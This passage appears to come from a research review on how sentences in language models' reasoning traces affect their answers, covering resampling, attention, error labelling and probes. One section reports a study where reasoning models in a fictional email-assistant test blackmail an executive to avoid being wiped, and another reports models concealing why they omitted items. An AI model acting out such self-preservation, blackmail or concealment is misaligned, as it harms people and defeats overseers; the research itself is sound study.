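| Bags of 5 | 30/5 = 6 | 20/5 = 4 |

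Only 20/3 visibly conflicts with the question. If "Wait" followed it in 90% of rollouts and followed the other three results in 10%, the conflict would be the main trigger. If "Wait" followed all four results 60% of the time, it would be a habit. A higher rate after 4 than after 6 would suggest that the model had detected the wrong product itself, since nothing else looks wrong. Another control would be to put the same slip in a question about litres of paint, where 20/3 is an acceptable answer. If "Wait" disappeared there, it would have been a response to the impossible number of bags and not to fractions in general.

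Rollouts alone would understate the effect of the useful "Wait", because rollouts from before the word already include a correction that the model makes reliably. Suppose that 90% of continuations from 20/3 write "Wait" and reach 10, and the rest give a wrong answer. The rollout estimate for 10 then rises only from 90% to 100% when the model writes "Wait". It falls to zero in the other 10% of cases, so the average stays at 90%, as the martingale property requires. Forced answering would show a bigger change, perhaps from an answer of 7 before the recheck to 10 after it. With a habitual "Wait" after 30/3 = 10, neither estimate would move much.

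Steering could then test whether confidence is part of the trigger. If adding the confidence direction at 20/3 stopped the model from writing "Wait" and led it to answer 7, low confidence would probably be part of how the model responds to the fraction. Cheng and colleagues steered at and after answer proposals and from the start of the trace, so they did not isolate a mid-calculation check like this.

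## Which sentences change the final answer

In the pens trace with bags of 3, the line "42 − 12 = 30" looks essential. A simple test would be to delete it and let the model continue from "3 × 14 = 42". The model would almost certainly subtract 12 again and still answer 10, so the test would suggest that the line doesn't matter, even though getting 10 requires subtracting the broken pens.

Editing the line, say to "42 − 12 = 25", causes a different problem, because the model would hardly ever write the new text at that point. The model may ignore the new line or correct it, so the test measures how the model handles a planted error, not what the original line contributed. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls such an edit *off-policy*. An *on-policy* replacement is one the model could plausibly have written itself, given the text so far. The surest way to get one is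 to have the model write it.

### Sampling the alternatives

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested how individual tokens affect the final answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each token of an answer, they took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. They then used a statistical model to find tokens where the distribution of final answers shifted abruptly. They found at least one shift in 63% of the answers on a task about joining the last letters of names and in 27% on school mathematics, but in none on a coin-flipping task. On a question about an actress, the right answer (Robin Tunney) was the most common until GPT-3.5 wrote the name "Mia", after which nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara. Other shifts were harder to explain, such as one at an opening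 bracket before a unit of measurement.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the idea to whole sentences. To measure the importance of a sentence $S_i$, they proceed as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before $S_i$ and sample 100 rollouts. Each begins with a replacement sentence $T_i$ and ends at an answer.
2. Cut the trace just after $S_i$ and sample 100 more. These give the distribution of answers with the sentence in place.
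3. Compare each $T_i$ with $S_i$ using an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors. Keep only the rollouts from step 1 where the cosine similarity is below 0.8, so that the replacement has a different meaning.
4. Measure how far the answers in the remaining rollouts differ from those in step 2.

The rollouts from just after one sentence also serve as the rollouts from just before the next, so 100 per sentence are enough. The result is the sentence's *counterfactual importance*, which is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

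$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

Suppose that 90% of the pens rollouts end at 10 and 10% end at 7 when a certain sentence is present, and that the split is 60% to 40% when the model writes something else. Then

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = -0.243 + 0.555 \approx 0.31$$

The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A score of zero would mean that the sentence had no effect on the answers. The score depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them here would give 0.23.

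### Plans and doubts

Bogdan and colleagues scored one right and one wrong trace for each of their ten problems. They stopped scoring each trace at the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. Among the common sentence types, plans and expressions of uncertainty had the highest average importance, while recalled facts and calculations scored lower. They found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1.

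Forced answering gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. With rollouts, a plan scores higher than the calculation it leads to if the plan makes that calculation nearly certain to follow.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each base-16 digit takes four bits, which makes 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal instead. This leads to 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, the right answer. In the rollouts, accuracy fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and then rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answering didn't show this rise, since the model had only proposed the conversion at that point. The team lists five alternatives to sentence 13. The two that led to the right answer both started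 converting the number, while vaguer ones such as "Let me think about the conversion process" led to a wrong one.

### Problems with the measure

A KL divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely. In the pens example, a sentence that cut the share of rollouts ending at 10 from 60% to 23% would also score 0.31. Du and colleagues add that the score can be high when probability only moves between two irrelevant answers. They prefer the *advantage*, the change in the probability of one chosen answer when the sentence is added, which is +0.3 in the worked example.

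Another problem is that the context sometimes determines the next sentence. Calculations, for example, were among the sentences that changed least when resampled. If 95 of the 100 replacements repeat the original sentence, only five rollouts remain to estimate what happens without it. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten such rollouts.

The similarity filter may also partly explain why calculations score so low, although it wouldn't explain why plans score high. "3 × 14 = 42" and "3 × 14 = 32" differ by one digit, so a general-purpose embedding model could easily rate their similarity above 0.8. The filter would then discard the replacement that changes the answer.

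Du and colleagues used no filter. They called a step *consequential* if it changed the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. With thinking mode off, only 1.8% of the steps written by a small Qwen3 model were consequential, and the share was even lower with thinking mode on. In traces that ended correctly, the steps most likely to be consequential with thinking mode off were expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, which roughly agrees with what Bogdan's team found. With thinking mode on, they were calculations and expressions of uncertainty. Du's steps are blocks of text between blank lines, so a step labelled as a calculation may also contain the decision to do it.

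A step with no advantage may still be necessary. The subtraction in the pens trace has an advantage near zero because the model would do it anyway.

Du and colleagues also tested whether language-model judges can pick out the consequential steps from the text. They scored the judges by the area under the precision–recall curve. A random ranking scores about 0.02 when 2% of steps are consequential, and sampling noise in the rollouts limited even a perfect judge to about 0.6. The best judge without special training reached only a ninth of that limit. After fine-tuning, judges scored about 0.3 on traces with wrong answers but at most 0.1 on traces with right ones. The 0.3 may overstate their ability, because in many of those wrong-answer traces the consequential step is the one that states the answer.

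### Following the attention

Researchers can also look for important sentences with less computation by examining attention. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head assigns its own weights to earlier tokens when it gathers information from them. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights over all the tokens in each pair of sentences, then computed how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread their attention widely, while others, which the team calls *receiver heads*, focused on a few sentences. Different receiver heads tended to focus on the same sentences.

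These heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and little to calculations. But self-checks had low counterfactual importance, so a sentence can receive a lot of attention without having much effect on the answer. Position also distorts the scores, because attention is divided among more sentences later in the trace.

To test whether receiver heads matter, the team switched them off. With all 1,920 heads working, the model solved 64% of a set of test problems. It solved 28% without the 512 strongest receiver heads, and 37% without 512 other heads from the same layers. With only 256 heads switched off, it solved 49% without receiver heads and 53% without the others, which is too close to distinguish. Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the difference is clear only after removing more than a quarter of the model's heads.

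*Attention suppression* measures the effect of one sentence on another more directly. The team blocked all attention to a sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed at each later token. The average change over the tokens in a later sentence gives the strength of the link between the two sentences. In the base-16 trace, the strongest links were between the decision to recheck the 20-bit answer and the later sentences that noted a discrepancy and explained it.

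For comparison, the team used the rollouts to build a similar map of links. It measures how much more often a later sentence's content appears when an earlier sentence is present than when the model writes something different in its place. In a problem about page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of several later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points. The three methods agree only modestly (Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 for identical ones):

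| Methods compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The correlation between suppression and resampling was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so the agreement is probably real. We should expect some disagreement, because rollouts are noisy and include indirect effects that suppression leaves out. But a correlation of 0.2 is weak, and using attention alone to find the most important sentences would miss many of them. These figures also concern effects on later sentences. For the final answer, the main evidence of agreement is that planning and uncertainty sentences rank near the top on both counterfactual importance and receiver-head attention.

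JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried the methods on legal reasoning in a five-day project for the ARENA training programme. They gave distilled R1 models invented criminal cases to judge, with a verdict of guilty or innocent, and focused on 18 cases where repeated runs gave different verdicts. The sentences that most affected the verdict generally recalled facts of the case rather than stating plans or doubts. This makes sense for a task that is mostly weighing evidence, and it suggests that the importance of planning is partly specific to mathematics.

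JeaniceK and colleagues also saw very little overlap among the sentences that scored highly on different measures, and contrasted this with the high correlations in *Thought Anchors*. However, they used a 70-billion-parameter model for resampling and an 8-billion-parameter one for removing sentences, and they computed no formal correlation between the two measures. The contrast is also smaller than it sounds, because the correlations in *Thought Anchors* were only about 0.2. The legal project found a similar correlation of 0.23 between attention and importance.

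*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that removes one sentence, leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, and measures how much less probable each later sentence becomes. The resulting scores explain the trace the model wrote, but they don't predict what it would have written without that sentence. In tests of how well the scores predict the model's behaviour, AttriCoT did better than the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors*, by up to 15% to 30% on school mathematics.

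With any method that scores existing text in this way, repetition can look like reasoning. In one legal trace, JeaniceK and colleagues found a strong link between two sentences 16 places apart. Both contained "The prosecution says" and mentioned the threshold, so the model may simply have been copying the wording.

### Content that comes back

A sentence's content can reappear later in the trace even after the sentence is replaced with one of a different meaning. Suppose the pens model writes "I should recheck the multiplication", and a rollout replaces this with "Let me look at the question again". Three lines later, the model may recheck the multiplication anyway. Counterfactual importance would then make the idea look unimportant, because it was present in both sets of rollouts.

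Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling each time the idea reappears. After replacing a sentence, they search the new continuation for the closest match to the original. If the match is close enough, they resample from that point and search again. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds before its content no longer reappears. They then calculate *counterfactual++ importance* by comparing the original rollouts only with those where the content never reappears.

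They applied this to a scenario where a model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. From each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces in which the model went on to blackmail him. Sentences about the model's own survival, such as "My primary goal is survival," had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was also close to zero (0.001 to 0.003), so the models blackmailed the executive about as often without them. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail scored higher.

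The result for survival statements is more informative than the result for planning. Planning scores high partly by definition, because a model can hardly send a threatening email without planning one somewhere, so traces without such a plan will almost always be traces without blackmail. Survival statements have no such built-in connection to the outcome, and removing them made almost no difference. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are rationalisations, but caution that a motive could be present in the activations without depending on them.

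The team also tested how much it matters that replacements are on-policy. At influential points in the blackmail traces and in similar whistleblowing traces, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or the like. Some were handwritten and some came from other traces. Others came from the model itself, which they had resampled at that point until it wrote something with the intended meaning. The resampled sentences changed the rate of blackmail much more, and in some cases eliminated it. A judge also checked the text around each insertion. This is how often the insertion had no visible effect there:

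| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two decision-making tasks, the model was least likely to ignore sentences it had produced in context. In mathematics, it was most likely to ignore them, though they still scored slightly higher than the others on a separate measure of effect size. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Resampled sentences, such as "However, that's speculative", also tend to be more specific to the matter being discussed than handwritten ones, which may be as vague as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." Some of the advantage of resampling may therefore come from more specific content rather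 than from the text being more natural for the model.

### Moving a trace to another prompt

A sentence can also carry the influence of something the trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues studied this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions where a hint towards a wrong answer made the 14-billion-parameter distilled model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they picked a trace that ended at the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of the trace after it, and sampled 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

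The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, and no single sentence accounted for most of the change. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. They think the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back over a step, and the effects add up.

The share of hinted answers was bound to rise somewhat, because every one of these traces ends at the hinted answer and almost any model would give that answer by the last few sentences. Transplanting traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful control. It is more informative that the share rose gradually, since it could have stayed flat and then jumped. But models may also reach wrong answers gradually without hints. Du and colleagues found that, with thinking mode on,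 their small model arrived at wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and through one sudden step in 24%.

Du and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result when they left the hint in the prompt. Only 15% of traces then contained a consequential step, compared with 58% without the hint. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, so the answer was often settled before the trace began and no sentence could have much effect. The transplant experiment removes the hint from the prompt, so it measures the effect of the text alone.

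### Putting words in the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the effect of the text more bluntly. They asked three reasoning models for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, where one item almost always appears. At the start of the trace, they inserted a thought with an instruction to leave that item out and a reason that was either extreme (Einstein was human, and the model hates humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). They used 50 questions and generated 100 samples per question for each condition and model, for a total of 45,000, of which 30,000 had an inserted thought. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

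| | R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item included, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item included, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item included, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason disclosed | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason disclosed | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the output, even though it was off-policy. However, it was a direct order about the answer, and the question was subjective, so the model had no mistake to find. The experiment shows that a trace can determine the answer, but not that a typical sentence does.

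The models mostly gave other reasons for the omission, such as covering a range of fields. The disclosure rates may understate how often the models disclosed the real reason, because they appear to cover all 30,000 runs, including those where the item stayed on the list and there was no omission to explain. R1 kept the item in 43.6% of the runs with a plausible reason. If all its disclosures came from the remaining runs, its disclosure rate in those runs was about 63%. The same correction raises R1's rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%, so the finding that models rarely disclose an extreme reason still holds.

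### The cost of resampling

At the average sentence length in *Thought Anchors*, a trace of 150 sentences has about 4,400 tokens. A rollout from a typical point has about half the trace left to write, or 2,200 tokens. With 100 rollouts per sentence, the total is

$$150 \times 100 \times 2{,}200 = 33 \text{ million tokens}$$

That is 7,500 times the length of the trace. A trace ten times as long would need about 3.3 billion tokens, because it has ten times as many sentences and each rollout is ten times as long. Measuring resilience adds further rounds. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per answer, which cost roughly $2, because GPT-3.5's answers were short. AttriCoT needs about one forward pass per sentence, so the model would process around 660,000 tokens for the 150-sentence trace without generating any.

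One way to reduce computation is to spread the rollouts over many traces. Macar and colleagues did this to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate. They generated 500 traces for each version of a CV, sampled one rollout from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. For one candidate, remarks that the question was only whether to interview raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. For another, mentioning that he was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always came before a no but had hardly any effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Since this method averages over similar sentences, it can't isolate the effect of a particular sentence in one trace.

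Capping the length of each rollout is riskier. Suppose a model needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem and every rollout stops after 1,000. Rollouts will fail until the trace is about 2,000 tokens long and then start to succeed, so whichever sentence falls at that point will look like a breakthrough. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, checked for this by comparing capped continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. The study tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems, giving 178 model-problem pairs. In 84 pairs the problem counted as unsolved, and in 43 the model could already succeed from the first few tokens of the trace. Fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens solved 37 of the other 51, and only one of the 51 met Bulut's standard for a trace whose content made the difference.

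That standard was demanding because a partial trace had to beat a fresh start by 50 percentage points. In the nine cases where Bulut could compare long partial traces with fresh attempts at exactly the same total length, continuing the trace did better every time, by a median of 31 points. The earlier text helped in these cases, but mostly by saving the model work it could have redone with more tokens.

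## What counts as an error and where it enters

When the pens trace with bags of 5 ends at 4 instead of 6, the obvious culprit is the line "3 × 14 = 32". But the subtraction and division that follow also give wrong results, even though the model calculates both correctly from the numbers it has. The multiplication may not have doomed the trace either, since the model could still have gone back and checked it. A researcher looking for "the error" in a trace could mean any of the following:

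- An *invalid step* is false or doesn't follow from what came before.
- An *inherited error* is a step that follows correctly from a false premise.
- The *unrecoverable step* is the step after which sampled continuations almost never reach the right answer.

| | Bags of 3 | Bags of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 14 = 32 | invalid | invalid |
| 32 − 12 = 20 | inherited error | inherited error |
| Division | inherited error | inherited error |
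| After "Wait" | correct | no recheck |
| Unrecoverable step | none, since the answer is right | depends on the rollouts |

With bags of 5, suppose 40% of continuations sampled after the multiplication reach 6, compared with 20% after the subtraction and 2% after the division. The unrecoverable step is then the division, although its arithmetic is correct. If the model never rechecks a product, the unrecoverable step is the multiplication. If 20% of continuations still recover after the division, the trace may have no unrecoverable step, and the wrong answer may be due to chance.

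### Labelling steps by hand

Researchers began with invalid steps, which people can label by reading. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for competition problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise, so unreasonable steps counted as negative along with false ones. Read literally, the instructions even made a correct step negative if its calculations were hard to check. Labelers stopped at the first negative step.

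Other definitions mix different notions of error more openly. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a 2022 definition that counts a step as a "significant error" if it is incorrect or if it rules out the right solution unless the model revises that step.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find only the earliest error in each solution. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications. Three annotators checked each solution, and the team added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed, and kept 3,400. The table shows how often the first three annotators agreed, and how many solutions with a correct final answer contained an error.

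| Problems | Agreement, solutions with an error | Agreement, solutions without one | Right answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

These agreement rates cover only the solutions the team kept, so agreement across all solutions was lower. Part of the disagreement was due to the difficulty of the problems. Annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, and the team eventually gave them reference solutions.

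Annotators can also disagree because the category is vague. Whether a solution skips a crucial justification, for example, depends on how much the reader is willing to fill in. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for information to answer questions, used a frontier model to check step labels from another model. Agreement was almost perfect for answers, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For intermediate reasoning, where the label depended on whether a step added "new useful information", kappa was only 0.12. This second figure is rough because reasoning steps made up just a tenth of the sample.

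Steps after the first error are also hard to judge. If a solution says that $x = 2$ when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be flawless and still give a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only for the earliest error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a prefix that contains an error stays erroneous however the model continues. By that standard, the trace with bags of 3 is still erroneous when it reaches the right answer.

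Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, instead record which earlier steps each step relies on. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A language model identifies the premises, checks the step's arithmetic in isolation, and checks its logic against the premises alone. A step that passes these checks but has an incorrect premise counts as an inherited error, which they call an accumulation error. In the bags-of-3 trace, "42 − 12 = 30" relies on the corrected product, so it counts as correct despite the earlier slip. Checking steps against their premises made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate.

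Some failures contain no false statement to label. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failures by a model that averaged 27.8% accuracy, and located a false equation in only 32.9% of them. In the others, the model may have misread the question or chosen an unsuitable method, neither of which has to produce a false equation.

### The best answer still within reach

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues define failure by what the model can still achieve. They start from $V_t$, the chance of reaching the right answer from step $t$. The *best reachable value* is the highest value at that step or any later step of the same trace:

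$$V_t^{*} = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The unrecoverable step is the first one where this falls to 0.1 or below:

$$t_{\text{unrecoverable}} = \min\{t : V_t^{*} \le 0.1\}$$

Step 0 is the question by itself. Here is an example with eight rollouts at each step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

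The unrecoverable step is step 4. An earlier rule picks the first step with the lowest value, which is step 2, even though two of the eight continuations from step 3 succeed. A zero at step 2 could easily be bad luck, since all eight continuations would fail about 10% of the time even if the true success rate there were 25%. In the team's data, the two rules picked the same step in 15.4% of cases for a model with 4 billion parameters and 12.5% for one with 8 billion.

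The new rule can instead place the step too late. A prefix counts as recoverable if just one of eight rollouts succeeds, a rate of 0.125. A prefix with a true success rate of 5% has about a 34% chance of at least one success in eight. With five such prefixes in a row, the chance that at least one looks recoverable is about 87%. Subhnil and colleagues reduced this problem by retesting some prefixes with 16 rollouts, where a single success is a rate of only 0.0625. They also count a rollout as successful whenever its final answer is right, even if the argument is flawed.

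Their definition sorts wrong traces into three types:

- In a *capability gap*, the best reachable value is already 0.1 or below at step 0.
- In a *lost trace*, it starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below partway through.
- In a *near miss*, it stays above 0.1 at every step tested, but the trace still ends in a wrong answer.

The team applied this to Qwen3 models with thinking mode on, using 35,854 hard mathematics problems and usually four traces per problem. They merged short paragraphs until each step had at least 400 tokens, and sampled rollouts from roughly every second step. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 56% of the wrong traces were capability gaps, 39% were lost traces and 5% were near misses. The shares for the larger model were 53%, 38% and 9%.

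The rollouts can't establish that a "capability gap" is a lack of capability, because each rollout stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to about 16,000. A problem that takes the model 8,000 tokens to solve could therefore look unsolvable if the trace goes wrong early, as with the capped rollouts that Bulut examined. The team acknowledges that the types depend on the token limits, the threshold and the number of rollouts.

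A model may also be able to solve a problem that it rarely solves with ordinary sampling. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) tried several remedies on 1,423 problems that small models had failed at least once. Retrying was enough for 43% of the problems, and nothing they tried worked for 20%. For the remaining 37%, retrying failed at least half the time and another remedy did at least 5 percentage points better. Most of these remedies mixed the model's next-token scores with those of an earlier version of the model, so that tokens the model had confidently rejected could get the highest score.

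A model with a capability gap can be very unlikely to find the right answer and still be undecided among several wrong ones. Du and colleagues found that a small Qwen3 model with thinking mode on favoured its eventual wrong answer throughout the trace in only 12.4% of its wrong responses.

The idea that a single step makes a trace fail also needs qualifying. Subhnil and colleagues report that the best reachable value was usually already low just before the unrecoverable step. With eight rollouts, a drop from one success to none is enough to cross the threshold. When a trace slides gradually towards a wrong answer, as in the cases Du's team found, the threshold marks where the last realistic chance disappears, and it would be misleading to blame that step for the failure.

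### What the probes detected

Finding the unrecoverable step with rollouts takes a lot of compute, so Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes could find it from activations alone. Their *confidence probe* is a small transformer that takes activations from two of the model's layers at each step and predicts whether the final answer will be right. At the end of the trace, it had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as backtracking frequency and average sentence length, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

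The team had decided in advance that a probe would need a lead of at least 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and this probe's lead was smaller. Adding its score to the text features still raised their AUROC by about 0.04.

The probe overlooked most of the wrong traces. The table shows how often it gave a wrong trace at least a 50% chance of being right:

| Overlooked by the probe | 4B model | 8B model |
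|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | 72% | 80% |
| Lost traces | 71% | 81% |
| Near misses | 49% | 47% |

These high rates partly reflect the choice of cutoff. More than 80% of the larger model's traces were right, so a well-calibrated probe's estimate that a trace is right should drop below 50% only when there is strong evidence of an error. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

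But the cutoff doesn't explain why near misses were easier to catch. After the team controlled for trace length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best reachable value at the start, the probe still overlooked lost traces 12.5 percentage points more often than near misses at 8B. At 4B the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points the team had set as the smallest meaningful effect. The model may still be uncertain at the end of a near miss but settled on a wrong path in a lost trace, though the experiment doesn't test this. A monitor built on this probe would be poor at catching the traces where returning to an earlier step could help most.

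The activations contain information that separates lost traces from near misses, but how a probe uses it depends on the probe's training. For the 8B model, the confidence probe gave a random lost trace a higher score than a random near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, trained on the success rates of rollouts from wrong traces, did so only 40% of the time. The two probes read the same activations but differed in several design choices besides their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the reversal. The team thinks the labels caused it, because a near miss by definition has a higher success rate than a lost trace at the last step tested.

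Telling capability gaps from lost traces was harder. The confidence probe missed both types about equally often. A classifier using transcoder features from a finished wrong trace separated the two types with an AUROC of 0.72 at 8B, versus 0.67 for the best method that used no activations. At 4B the figures were 0.67 and 0.62. The lead of 0.055 at 8B met the team's standard, while the lead of 0.049 at 4B fell just short. The same classifier did worse on ordinary activations than on transcoder features.

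The probes failed most clearly at finding the unrecoverable step. The team compared them with a *length rule*, which looks only at the number of steps $L$ in the trace:

$$\hat{t} = \text{round}\big(f(L-1)\big)$$

The constant $f$ comes from other traces. With $f = 0.75$, the rule picks step 15 in every 21-step trace, whatever the model wrote. A prediction counted as a hit if it was within two steps of the unrecoverable step.

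| Probe | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained on unrecoverable steps | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| 4B, same design, tested on a second set of rollouts | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 8B, trained on rollout success rates | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The confidence probe gave little warning of the unrecoverable step either. In the 8B model, its predicted chance of a right answer was 3.5 percentage points lower at that step than at other steps. The difference was only half a point when the comparison was limited to steps at a similar position in the trace.

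The activations may still contain the information despite these results. Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points, though the lead was not reliable when the team changed one of the training weights. The labels are also noisy, as the two sets of rollouts disagreed about the failure type of 84 out of 815 lost traces. In addition, the probes had often read activations from earlier in the text than intended, and for about half of the traces the reading for the final step came from a previous step. A probe with cleaner labels and correctly placed readings might do better.

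### The limits of a prefix

Subhnil and colleagues prove that even a probe that could extract everything in the text so far couldn't always determine the best reachable value, because that value depends on steps the model hasn't written yet.

Suppose that 6% of continuations of the bags-of-5 trace up to "32 − 12 = 20" reach the right answer. In one continuation out of ten, the model rereads the question, which raises its chance of success to 50%. In the other nine, the chance drops to about 1%. Suppose also that two traces share this prefix and both end at the wrong answer, 4. In the first, the model reread the question but still failed, so the best reachable value at the subtraction was 0.5. In the second, it went straight to the division, and the best reachable value was 0.06. The subtraction was therefore recoverable in the first trace and unrecoverable in the second, but a probe that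 reads only the shared prefix must give both the same score.

In general, a function $f$ of the prefix $s_t$ can recover the best reachable value exactly only if the prefix leaves no variation in it:

$$f(s_t) = V_t^{*} \ \text{ for some } f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{Var}(V_t^{*} \mid s_t) = 0$$

Better training data can't remove this limit, and neither can activations, which the model computes from the prefix. But the proof only rules out exact recovery. A probe could still estimate the average best reachable value, and the estimate could be very good if that value varies little in practice. The team did not measure this variation or use the proof to explain why their probes lost to the length rule. Some of those probes read the whole trace, so the limit didn't apply to them.

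### Early errors and late losses

In the lost traces, the unrecoverable step came late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite, since more than 85% of the errors in its data began in the first 30% of the trace.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Subhnil and colleagues |
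|---|---|---|
| Model | R1 distilled, 1.5B | Qwen3, 4B and 8B |
| Problems | AMC and AIME competitions | hard problems from two large datasets |
| Who finds the error | Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks | rollouts |
| What they locate | a change from valid to invalid steps | the last realistic chance of success |
| Result | mostly in the first 30% | median at 70% or 75% |

The definitions could account for much of the gap. Zhu and colleagues first describe an invalid step as one that introduces an error which prevents the right answer, and later as one that isn't logically valid given the question and the preceding steps. The first description suggests an unrecoverable step, but the judge read the text and did not sample continuations to check whether the right answer was still possible. The labels therefore probably mark logically invalid steps, whether or not the model could recover from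 them. They also seem to leave out inherited errors, since 43.5% of the traces had exactly one invalid step. A model can make an error a fifth of the way through a trace and keep some chance of correcting it until much later, so an early error and a late loss can occur in the same trace.

The teams also counted different traces. The medians of 70% and 75% exclude capability gaps, which are traces where the best reachable value is too low from the start. These traces have an unrecoverable step of 0 and make up about 58% of all the traces that became unrecoverable. Zhu and colleagues did not exclude them. When they resampled from the last valid step before an error, only slightly more than 20% of the failed traces produced at least one right answer. Many of the others would probably count as capability gaps under the rollout definition, and an early mistake in such a trace may have made little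 difference.

An error's relative position also depends on how much the model writes after it. An error at step 10 is a quarter of the way through a 40-step trace but a tenth of the way through a 100-step one. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong traces were much longer than right ones and that most of the extra text came after the error. That extra text makes the error's relative position earlier.

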